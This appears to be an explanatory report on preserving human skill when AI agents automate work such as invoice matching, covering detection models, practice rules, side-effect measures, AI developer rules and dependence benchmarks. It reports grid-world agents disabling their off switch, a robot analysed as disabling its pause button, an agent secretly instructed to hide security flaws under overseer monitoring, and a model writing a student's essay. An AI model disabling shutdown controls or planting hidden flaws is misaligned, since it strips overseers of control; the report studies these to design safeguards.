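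If the clerks get 57 of the 60 right before the handover and 48 right on a similar set a year later, chance is an unlikely explanation. A score of 54 would be much harder to interpret. The second set should be about as difficult as the first and cover only rules the clerks knew at the time of the handover. Otherwise the firm could mistake harder invoices for lost skill, much as a change in patients may have affected the Polish result.

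The firm should also repeat the later test after a day or two, using different invoices and clearly asking the clerks to take care. If their score recovers to 57, they were probably out of practice or not trying very hard, and a short refresher would be enough. If it stays at 48, they need retraining before the firm can count on them in an outage.

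## How much skill to keep in reserve: Gan and Gan's detection model

A year after the handover, the firm can test whether its clerks still match invoices as well as they did before. To act on the result, it has to know how good they need to be, and it has to plan their practice long before the test. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) provides a way to calculate how much skill and practice they need. Its model covers people who must catch a particular kind of error when the automated checker they normally use stops working.

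### The accounting rule

The model starts from a simple rule: future capacity equals surviving capacity plus newly effective training. In symbols,

K′ = q · K + u

K is people's present ability to catch the error without the checker, and K′ is their ability one period later. q is the share of K that survives the period, and u is the ability added by newly effective training and practice. A period can be any length, such as a month.

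Suppose an organisation needs a capacity of 1 and loses 10% of its capacity each period. If it starts training people when the checker fails, the training doesn't add capacity until four periods later. Until then, people have to rely on the skill they already have.

| Capacity | At the failure | 1 period later | 2 periods later | 3 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
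| Starting at 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1 |

Capacity shrinks three times before the last decision made without help from new training, so the starting stock has to be 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, the starting stock has to be the required capacity divided by q^(L−1), where L is the number of periods before new training takes effect.

Training that is already under way reduces this figure. If a course worth 0.3 is due to take effect two periods after the failure, a starting stock of 1.111 is enough. The organisation also needs less if the checker returns sooner or if people regain their skill by doing the work during the outage.

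### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan measure capacity with an index from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good cases wrongly flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. The second term is needed because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. In the model, the square of d′ is the sum of what people could detect without special training, what their skill adds, and what the checker adds.

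Each additional unit of evidence usually improves detection less than the one before. In the paper's illustration, people wrongly flag 5% of good cases. The first unit of skill raises detection from about 13% to 30% with no checker, from 47% to 59% with the weakest of three checkers, and from 99.1% to 99.4% with the best. An organisation that weighs the cost of training against the harm from missed errors will therefore pay for less skill as its checker improves.

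| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These percentages come from a model with invented settings, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. Gan and Gan assume that people lose 15% of their skill each period and that the checker is down a fifth of the time. They also assume that new training takes effect from the next period, which is why the organisation with the best checker recovers so quickly.

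The figure of 21.5% is low even though the organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors. Over the long run, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest, so the better checker is worth having. But during failures, it misses 41.3% with the best and 23.0% with the weakest. Requiring it to be able to catch at least half the errors in any failure would raise its costs with the best checker by about 15%. It already meets that standard with the other two checkers.

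An organisation can't plan its reserve of skill from the checker's average uptime alone. When Gan and Gan replaced scattered failures with long ones but kept total downtime the same, the value of a first unit of skill fell from 2.46 to 1.98 while the checker was working, and rose to 4.38 once it had failed. An organisation that minimises its expected cost therefore has less reason to train people before a long outage than during one.

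### Where the result fails

The result holds only if people's skill adds something while the checker is working. If people matter only after a failure, a better checker doesn't by itself make their skill less valuable. The clerks in the running example would matter only after a failure, because the agent would do all the matching. Their skill would decline simply because the proposal takes away their practice. The accounting rule still applies to them.

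Some tools also make experts more valuable, such as by producing evidence that only an expert can interpret. In the model, skill and the checker can reinforce each other if people are allowed to wrongly flag at most about 2.3% of good cases. Even then, the result holds if the checker catches at least half the errors without specialist help.

Gan and Gan also assume that people and the checker make independent mistakes, that people know when the checker has failed, and that errors are equally common at all times. A faulty software update could easily break the last two assumptions by introducing errors and disabling the checker without anyone noticing. An organisation that had planned for the average error rate would then have too little skill in reserve. The Polish colonoscopy study found the kind of decline the model predicts, but Gan and Gan accept that the study doesn't isolate the cause.

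### Practice minimums in nuclear power and aviation

Some regulators already require people to keep in practice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires operators of US nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to remain active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse events such as a loss of coolant, on a simulator if necessary.

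The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires US airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days. Pilots can do these in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The rule doesn't specify how much of this flying the pilot must do without automation.

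Both rules count activity, which is easy to verify but may not match the amount of practice a person needs. A newer US rule for advanced reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, does not set a number of shifts. Each plant has to design a programme for keeping operators proficient, including steps for those who fall behind, and get the regulator's approval. This is closer to Gan and Gan's approach, in which the required level of detection determines the amount of practice.

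Encouraging practice achieves less if no one measures it. In January 2013, the FAA urged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's audit *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had not determined whether airlines were doing so. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during a test.

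The FAA replied that a new training rule would add manual exercises. The recommended practices in its later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), cover manual flying.

### Which flying skills last

The kind of skill affects how often people need to practise it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

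Casner and colleagues then tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, though only two ever practised with all the main aids switched off. Their navigation was much weaker. Without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the route without a significant error. The researchers also gave each pilot a faulty altimeter and disabled the automatic warning. All 16 noticed something was wrong, but 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

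The study has no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that sitting beside an automated system without following its work does little to preserve skill.

Hand-flying skill may decline too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test of 126 airline pilots in which long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did.

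Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the 4 they needed, and they tended to overestimate their ability. A manager should therefore test the clerks instead of asking them whether they could still do the job. The clerks probably also need regular practice, since their work is mostly mental.

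### A check to run before removing routine work

A reviewer can turn the accounting rule into a check by writing down five things before anyone gives up the work:

1. The error people must catch without the tool, the share of such errors they must catch, and the share of good cases they may wrongly flag.
2. Their present unaided detection rate, measured on cases with known answers. If real errors are rare, the reviewer can plant some in copies of old cases.
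3. The share of skill they are likely to lose each month without practice.
4. The time before retraining would start to help.
5. The planned practice, and how much skill it should add.

In the running example, suppose the error is approving an invoice for goods that never arrived. The firm wants the clerks to catch at least 80% of these errors while wrongly holding no more than 5% of good invoices. In a test before the handover, they catch 95% and wrongly hold 5%. The firm assumes that they would lose 10% of their skill a month and that retraining would take three months to help. (All these figures are invented, and the calculation borrows Gan and Gan's value of 0.25 for an untrained person.)

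- Present skill: (1.645 + 1.645)² − 0.25 = 10.6
- Skill needed to catch 80%: (1.645 + 0.842)² − 0.25 = 5.9
- Reserve needed when the agent stops: 5.9 / 0.9² = 7.3

If the clerks' present work just maintains their skill, that work must add about 1.06 to it each month to replace the 10% they lose. Suppose 2% of the 900 monthly invoices contain the error, so the clerks see 18 examples a month, and each example adds equally to their skill. The table compares the results of three plans if the agent stops a year after the handover.

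| | No practice | One ordinary day's invoices a month | One day's invoices a month, 15 with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the error per month | 0 | About 1 | 15 |
| Skill after a year (7.3 needed) | 3.0 | 3.4 | 9.3 |
| Errors caught when the agent stops | 56% | 60% | 93% |
| Errors caught two months later | 50% | 53% | 87% |
| Result | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The two practice plans take the same 7.5 hours a month. A drill using an ordinary day's 45 invoices includes about one example of the error, so it can test whether the clerks can start work quickly but does little to maintain their skill at detecting the error. Assuming that planted errors teach as much as real ones is optimistic, since clerks who know they are in a drill may look harder than usual.

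A single early test could mislead the firm. Without practice, the clerks would still catch 88% of errors after three months, and their skill would be 7.7, just above the reserve, but it would fall below the reserve a month later. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 errors and 100 good cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, so the firm could hardly distinguish the clerks' three-month score from their score at the handover.

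The result also depends heavily on how fast the clerks lose skill, which is "visible only later". If they lost 3% a month instead of 10%, they would pass after a year without practice. The agent can read the planned practice in its proposal, and a manager can set the target and estimate the retraining time. But the firm has to assume a cautious rate of loss and correct it after several tests.

If the reserve turns out too small, the firm can accept more false alarms during an outage. In Gan and Gan's illustration, letting people wrongly flag 20% of good cases instead of 5% raises detection at the first failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. The same change would raise the unpractised clerks' detection from 56% to 83% on the day the agent stops. They would then wrongly hold about 176 good invoices a month instead of 44, and have to clear each one within five working days.

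## Formal measures of lost options: tests in small simulated worlds

Gan and Gan's model covers the ability to catch one kind of error. Researchers have also looked for a general measure of how many options an action destroys, which an agent could calculate before acting. Two early measures, from 2018 and 2019, come from research on side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes to its surroundings while doing a task. Their designers tested them in grid worlds, which are small simulated boards made of squares. Later researchers built on this work to measure people's options and to supervise language models.

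### Relative reachability

A simple measure would check only whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. It would give the maximum penalty for anything irreversible, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare ninety-nine others. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability so that the penalty grows with the damage. It starts from how easily the agent can get from one state of the world to another:

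R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps from state x to state y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, E means the expected value, and max means that the agent takes the best available route. R is 1 if the agent is already in state y and 0 if it can never get there. The measure then averages the losses over all states:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

Here c is the current state, b is the baseline state, S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of them, and the sum runs over every state s in S. Because negative differences count as zero, states that have become easier to reach don't offset those that have become harder.

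In the invoice example, suppose each step is one day and the discount factor is 0.9. If the clerks can resume manual matching in one day, that option scores 0.9. Suppose that under the proposal a restart would take fifteen days, longer than in the earlier outage example because the clerks would also need retraining. The option then scores 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, so the loss is about 0.69.

The discount does not depend on the firm's deadline. Lengthening the restart from one day to four lowers the score by 0.24, and so does lengthening it from five days to ten. With two clerks working at full speed, the firm could wait four days without a late payment, but a ten-day wait would make many payments late.

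In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the box aside, and the agent could later push it back, though the agent would end up on the other side of the box. Neither push is strictly reversible, so the simple measure penalised both equally and the agent took the shortest route. Relative reachability penalised the push into the corner more, because that push rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, and the agent took the longer route.

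That result held for all three baselines. However, the discounted version of relative reachability passed both the sushi and vase tests only with the stepwise baseline.

Another test included a switch that people could use to turn the agent off. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch. Staying on gave it more reachable states than being shut down would have, and this measure doesn't penalise such gains.

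### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. They assumed that designers will sometimes give an agent the wrong goal and correct it later. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one. Their penalty for an action is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

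where s is the current state, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn on an additional goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The sum runs over all the additional goals. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the reward for its actual task and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The scale is the sum of Q_i(s, ∅) over the same goals, which stops the penalty from depending on the units of reward.

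Each additional goal assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and none described a side effect. The researchers normally used 30 of these goals, but five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Their explanation is that a single action, such as jamming a crate into a corner, affects the agent's ability to pursue a great many goals.

They tested several versions on five tasks. In each task, the agent had to avoid one thing: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet that was on its way to someone.

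| | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
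| Attainable utility, penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The starting-state baseline made the agent block the pallet, which is similar to taking the sushi off the belt, and the inaction baseline made it return the vase. Penalising only losses made it disable the off switch, for the same reason as in Krakovna and colleagues' test. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tasks if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalised gains, so the results in the table reflect those design choices more than the difference between states and goals.

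The successful version also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model passed four tasks but disabled the off switch, because it compared only the immediate effects of acting with those of doing nothing.

### Whose options count

The calculation of 0.69 used the time the clerks would need, but in both original formulas the options are the agent's. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures "indexical", meaning that they measure the world by what the agent can achieve in it.

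This is a serious gap when testing for dependency. If the invoice agent archives the written procedure, it can probably still open the archive. If the clerks forget how to match a part-delivery, the agent can still do it. Its own options hardly change in either case, so neither measure would penalize it much. Turner and colleagues protected the agent's options because they wanted designers to be able to give the agent a better goal. But the firm finds out how dependent it is when the agent is unavailable, and the agent's options don't help the firm then.

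### Measures of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure what people can achieve. Their formula for one person's power is

W = log₂ Σ V_g²

where V_g is the probability that the person attains goal g, given how that person, other people and the robot are likely to behave. The sum runs over all the goals the person might have, so the robot doesn't need to know the actual one. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore favours reliable options.

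When the researchers combine several people's power, they give extra weight to those who have little. If one person drops from one bit of power to zero, no increase for someone who already has at least one bit can make up for it. Under this rule, an agent could not justify taking away a clerk's last choice by giving the finance director more power.

One test of the measure used a grid world where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The robot received no reward for reaching that goal and didn't know what it was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a proof of concept with one person and one door, and it did not test whether the person came to need the robot.

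The measure can also discourage a robot from letting people switch it off. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of explicit requirements and analyse a robot that can enable or disable its own pause button. Let y be a person's power with the robot's help, x their power without it, and p the probability that they will pause the robot at each step. When x and y are large, the robot does better to enable the button than to disable it only if

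p · γ · (y − x) < 1

where γ is the robot's discount factor. With x = 90, y = 100 and γ = 0.99, their simulation puts the limit on p at about 1 in 11. The difference y − x is a rough measure of dependence. If it doubled to 20, the approximate limit would fall to 1 in 20. The more a person depends on this robot, the less likely it is to leave the pause button working.

As a remedy, both papers propose, but do not test, making the robot plan as if it might fail. The 2026 paper suggests having the robot assume a chance at every step that it will stop working, so that it has a reason to avoid arrangements that collapse without it.

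In the invoice example, staff can have invoices matched at once while the agent works, which scores 1 whether or not the clerks remain available. If the agent assumes it will never fail, it will therefore find no loss from the proposal. Suppose instead there is a 5% chance that the agent is unavailable when staff need it. The score is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995 with a one-day restart and 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.21 = 0.96 with a fifteen-day restart. The difference is only 0.035, so a firm that could not survive a fifteen-day gap would have to set a separate limit for failures, as in Gan and Gan's model.

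The 2026 paper also describes a test that an agent could apply before acting. The test permits an action only if it leaves people's expected long-term power at least as high as if today's level lasted indefinitely. If that power is going to fall whatever the agent does, for example because a clerk is about to retire, the test could forbid every action, including doing nothing.

### Helping one person at another's expense

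A robot that increases one person's power can reduce somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a board of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and trained the assistant to help only the user. One version of the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. The other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

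The researchers then measured the bystander's empowerment over the next three steps and compared it with the result for an assistant that acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the random one.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
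| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant did not always leave the bystander worse off. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the outcome depended mostly on the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant focused on the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the other version already accounted for the bystander moving at random.

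The choice of baseline affects these results too. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not help the user. The study counts this as a loss because its baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. It would not count as a loss if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing. The percentages therefore include failures to help as well as harm.

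Yang and colleagues also added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The researchers gave both people equal weight but acknowledge there is no obvious way to choose the weights.

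Their main argument against the earlier measures also applies to dependency. A state can remain reachable even when a person's own actions no longer help bring it about. In the firm, the state "all invoices matched" stays reachable every night while the clerks lose the ability to achieve it themselves. The buyer who copies late deliveries into a private spreadsheet is in the bystander's position, because the agent works for the accounts office and may have no information about the spreadsheet.

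### From additional goals to AI overseers

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language models. Instead of calculating how well an agent could pursue additional goals, they have several smaller models, called overseers, score each action it might take. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for that action and its score for a cautious baseline action. The system subtracts the penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, from the agent's own rating of the action. It raises λ after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a harmless one:

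new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

Here the loss is 0 for a harmless outcome and up to 1 for a harmful one, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment.

In the main test, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten instances of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored each fix after seeing the proposed change and four random files from the project.

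| | Fixes chosen with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Overseers, target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Overseers, target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to the 5% target, but the agent solved only half as many problems as it did without oversight. In a text-based game with a 10% target, avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell only from 54 to 49.

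Overman and Bayati also compared their method with the original one in a grid world where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With a fixed λ, the agent visited 19 squares in a winter run and once waited 33 steps without moving. With an adjustable λ, it visited 36 squares and never waited more than 12 steps. The adjustable version did more harm in winter and less in summer. When the two methods harmed animals equally often overall, the adjustable version earned more reward.

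None of these overseers scored dependency, but a firm could ask one to judge how quickly staff could go back to doing the work themselves. The firm would have to change the penalty, which applies to any difference from the baseline. Otherwise, an action that made it easier for staff to resume the work would be penalized as much as one that made it equally harder.

Delay is a bigger problem, because the method learns from harm it has already observed. Overman and Bayati guarantee a limit on the average rate of harm. If harm takes up to D decisions to appear, they have to raise that limit by D divided by the number of decisions so far. Suppose a firm considers ten proposals a month and needs a year to see whether each one created a dependency. D is then 120. After two years and 240 decisions, the delay alone adds 50 percentage points, so with a 5% target the guaranteed limit is above 55%.

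### What an agent would need in an office

Naiff and Goel divide the problem of measuring impact into three parts: a default world for comparison, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what an action will do. A grid world supplies the prediction model and makes the other two fairly easy to define, but all three are difficult in an office.

The exact form of relative reachability compares every possible state with every other. An office described by only 20 yes-or-no facts has 1,048,576 possible states and more than a trillion pairs of them. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact calculation is impractical outside grid worlds and suggest using a representative selection of states. Attainable utility preservation avoids comparing every pair, but Turner and colleagues' agent practised each task 6,000 times, and a real firm can't repeatedly lose its clerks to learn the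 effects. The measures of human power also need a model of how people behave, including how quickly they forget.

Somebody also has to choose which options to count. Random goals worked on a small board because most of them involved the same few objects. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent without a sensible list might slightly unbalance the Earth and calculate that, over a billion years, this would noticeably change the planets' orbits. Killing everyone on Earth would look trivial in comparison if the agent measured impact by the amount of mass moved. A long list can also hide a loss. If manual matching is the only option affected in an office, its loss of 0.69 averages 0.14 in a list of five options and 0.007 in a list of 100. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving important states more weight, and people would have to help decide the weights.

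The baseline can also stop working as people come to depend on the agent. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Since a crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. Similarly, if an invoice agent that has worked for a year does nothing tonight, the invoices go unmatched, so carrying on looks like the cautious choice. The clerks are also out of practice by then, so the comparison leaves out the skill they have already lost. The firm needs to make the comparison before it approves the proposal, using a baseline in which the clerks still do the work.

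A reviewer can still use the basic idea on a small scale by listing the few things staff must be able to do if the agent stops, and estimating how long each would take with and without the proposal. The agent can calculate the scores, but the fifteen-day restart time is a manager's estimate until the firm runs a drill.

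## Rules and benchmarks for AI models: what they ask about dependence

An agent can't calculate lost options in an office as it can on a small simulated board, so AI developers rely largely on written rules. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document describing how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. Researchers have also built benchmarks, standard sets of tests for comparing models. The rules cover both what a model tells people and what it does to their files and systems, but the benchmarks that deal with dependence test almost entirely conversation.

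### Reliance that a person would endorse on reflection

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-purpose Claude models. They ask Claude not to encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence would be bad for them.

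An agent can check part of this before it acts, such as whether the trainee in the accounts office has asked in the conversation to learn how invoice matching works. But the standard concerns a judgement the person has not yet made. A manager who is pleased to save 150 staff hours a month may never have considered what happens when the agent stops working. The manager's approval is better evidence if the agent first explains that, under the proposal as written, a long outage would make payments late by the end of the first week.

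It is also unclear whose reflection counts in a firm. The manager approves the proposal, but the clerks lose their practice and their successors may never learn the work. Claude's Constitution distinguishes between people whose instructions Claude should follow and others whose interests it should still consider, and the clerks could easily belong to the second group. If the manager would endorse the arrangement on reflection and the clerks would not, the agent should presumably raise the problem and then accept the manager's decision, since the constitution asks Claude to respect reasonable business choices.

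Two of the document's other examples apply here, although neither is about dependence. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants to hear about any others it notices, and a user who asks for help with a program probably doesn't want it rewritten in another language. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent should mention that its plan removes the manual fallback, and should hesitate to move the firm's rules from an ordinary document to a provider's own format. Refusing the whole task would not be a safe alternative, because Askell and colleagues count unhelpfulness as a real downside.

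Askell and colleagues also discuss dependence on a much larger scale, where society could give AI systems power that becomes effectively impossible to take back, perhaps without anyone deciding to do so. They want to avoid granting such power for now wherever possible. An invoice agent holds no power of this kind, but a tester can likewise ask whether the firm could still withdraw the agent's role a year later.

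### OpenAI's rules on side effects

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has more specific rules for agents. OpenAI added them in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Its summaries of later updates, the latest from August 2026, mention no change to these rules.

One rule requires the agent and the user to agree on the limits of the agent's work. The limits cover which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The agent may not exceed them even if it thinks the user would benefit. They must also set a time when the agent stops unless somebody renews its permission. But OpenAI also warns against asking for confirmation too often, because people may get used to approving everything.

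Under another rule, the agent should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. Before an irreversible step, it should consider backing up the current state, doing a trial run, and documenting what it does and how to undo it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to archive them instead, so the user can recover them.

The invoice agent could follow that example and still leave the firm dependent. It proposes to archive the written procedure, but the clerks may not be able to open the archive. OpenAI also prefers changes the assistant can easily reverse to ones the user would have to reverse. This makes sense while the assistant is working, but during an outage the firm's staff need to be able to reverse changes without the agent. The advice to document how to undo each step helps, provided the agent stores the instructions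 where staff can read them.

A section added to the Model Spec in October 2025 deals with dependence more directly, discouraging language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It has little bearing on operational dependence, such as a firm that can no longer match its own invoices. A separate rule forbids the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other model providers as a goal of its own. An agent would break this rule if it chose its provider's memory format to keep the firm paying, but not if it chose the format for convenience, even though the firm's switching cost would be the same.

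The table sorts the main requirements by how an agent could check them.

| Question | Developer | Observability class |
|---|---|---|
| Has the person said they want to learn? | Anthropic | Readable now |
| Is there a backup? | OpenAI | Readable now |
| Is the action within the agreed cost, tools and time? | OpenAI | Readable now, if someone recorded the limits |
| Which files and programs would the action change? | OpenAI | Computable from a model of the system |
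| Did the user intend this side effect? | OpenAI | Answerable by a person |
| Would the person endorse the reliance on reflection? | Anthropic | Partly answerable by a person, otherwise visible only later |

Other requirements call for judgement even when the agent has all the facts. For example, OpenAI wants each action to be proportionate to its purpose, so an agent has to judge whether saving 150 hours a month justifies losing a fallback.

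Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow the documents, so researchers have to test the models to find out how they behave.

### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their own actions. The researchers chose six behaviours and wrote a few example messages for each. GPT-4.1 then generated 3,000 more messages per behaviour and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, grouped similar ones and selected 500 varied messages as the final tests.

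They sent these messages to 25 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply by starting at 10 and deducting points for listed faults. The table shows the average score for each behaviour as a percentage.

| Desired behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid manipulating values | Puts an unusual preference, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money or other ordinary benefits | 42.1% |
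| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a detailed paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out essential information | 24.2% |

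The learning test comes closest to measuring loss of skill. In one example, a statistics student asks for help understanding a result "without directly explaining it". One model asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, and scored 10. Another explained the result and received the minimum score of 0, after 18 points of deductions, including 7 for supplying the answer. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest average on this test, 62.0%. The best OpenAI model, GPT-5, averaged 42.9%.

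Sturgeon and colleagues see a tension between supporting agency and training models to follow instructions. It is clearest in the test of whether a model defers decisions to the user, because the user explicitly asks the model to decide. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on this test and xAI's 17.8%. Models typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

The tension explains only some of the low scores. In the learning test, a model that supplies the answer fails both to follow the user's instruction and to support learning. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models so heavily to answer questions that the models answer even when users ask them not to. If users say they want to learn, a firm could therefore get better results from a model that follows their wishes more closely.

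More capable models didn't always do better. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored only 12% to 24%. But on asking clarifying questions, twelve older models scored below 10%, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81%. A high score on that test doesn't show that an agent would ask whether a fallback exists. The test messages lack information the model needs for a good answer, whereas the invoice agent can match every invoice without knowing whether the clerks could take over.

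The scoring seems reasonably sound. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, o3's scores agreed better with the average human rating than individual people's ratings did. But the benchmark measures only a model's reply to a single message. The controlled trials of skill loss tested what people could do afterwards, which is much stronger evidence about dependency. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend such trials and advise developers not to use the benchmark's scores as a training target.

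### ImpactBench and cognitive offloading

Longer conversations give a model more chances to take over someone's work. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests ten newer models in conversations of up to six turns, with an AI model playing the user. Its 809 criteria come from 26 benchmarks, including HumanAgencyBench. Each criterion requires the model either to show a helpful behaviour or to avoid a harmful one.

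One of the 26 benchmarks covers cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. It checks, for instance, whether a model asks guiding questions and avoids giving examples that replace the user's own work. The models showed the helpful behaviours in 51.9% of conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 22.9%. Harmful behaviour appeared in 324 of 420 conversations, which covered seven criteria for harmful behaviour, with six conversations per criterion for each of ten models.

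In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the thesis and outline of a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas. Under pressure, it supplied the thesis, the outline and then a whole essay that it described as "ready to paste in". It did most of the student's thinking, although it later refused to invent citations.

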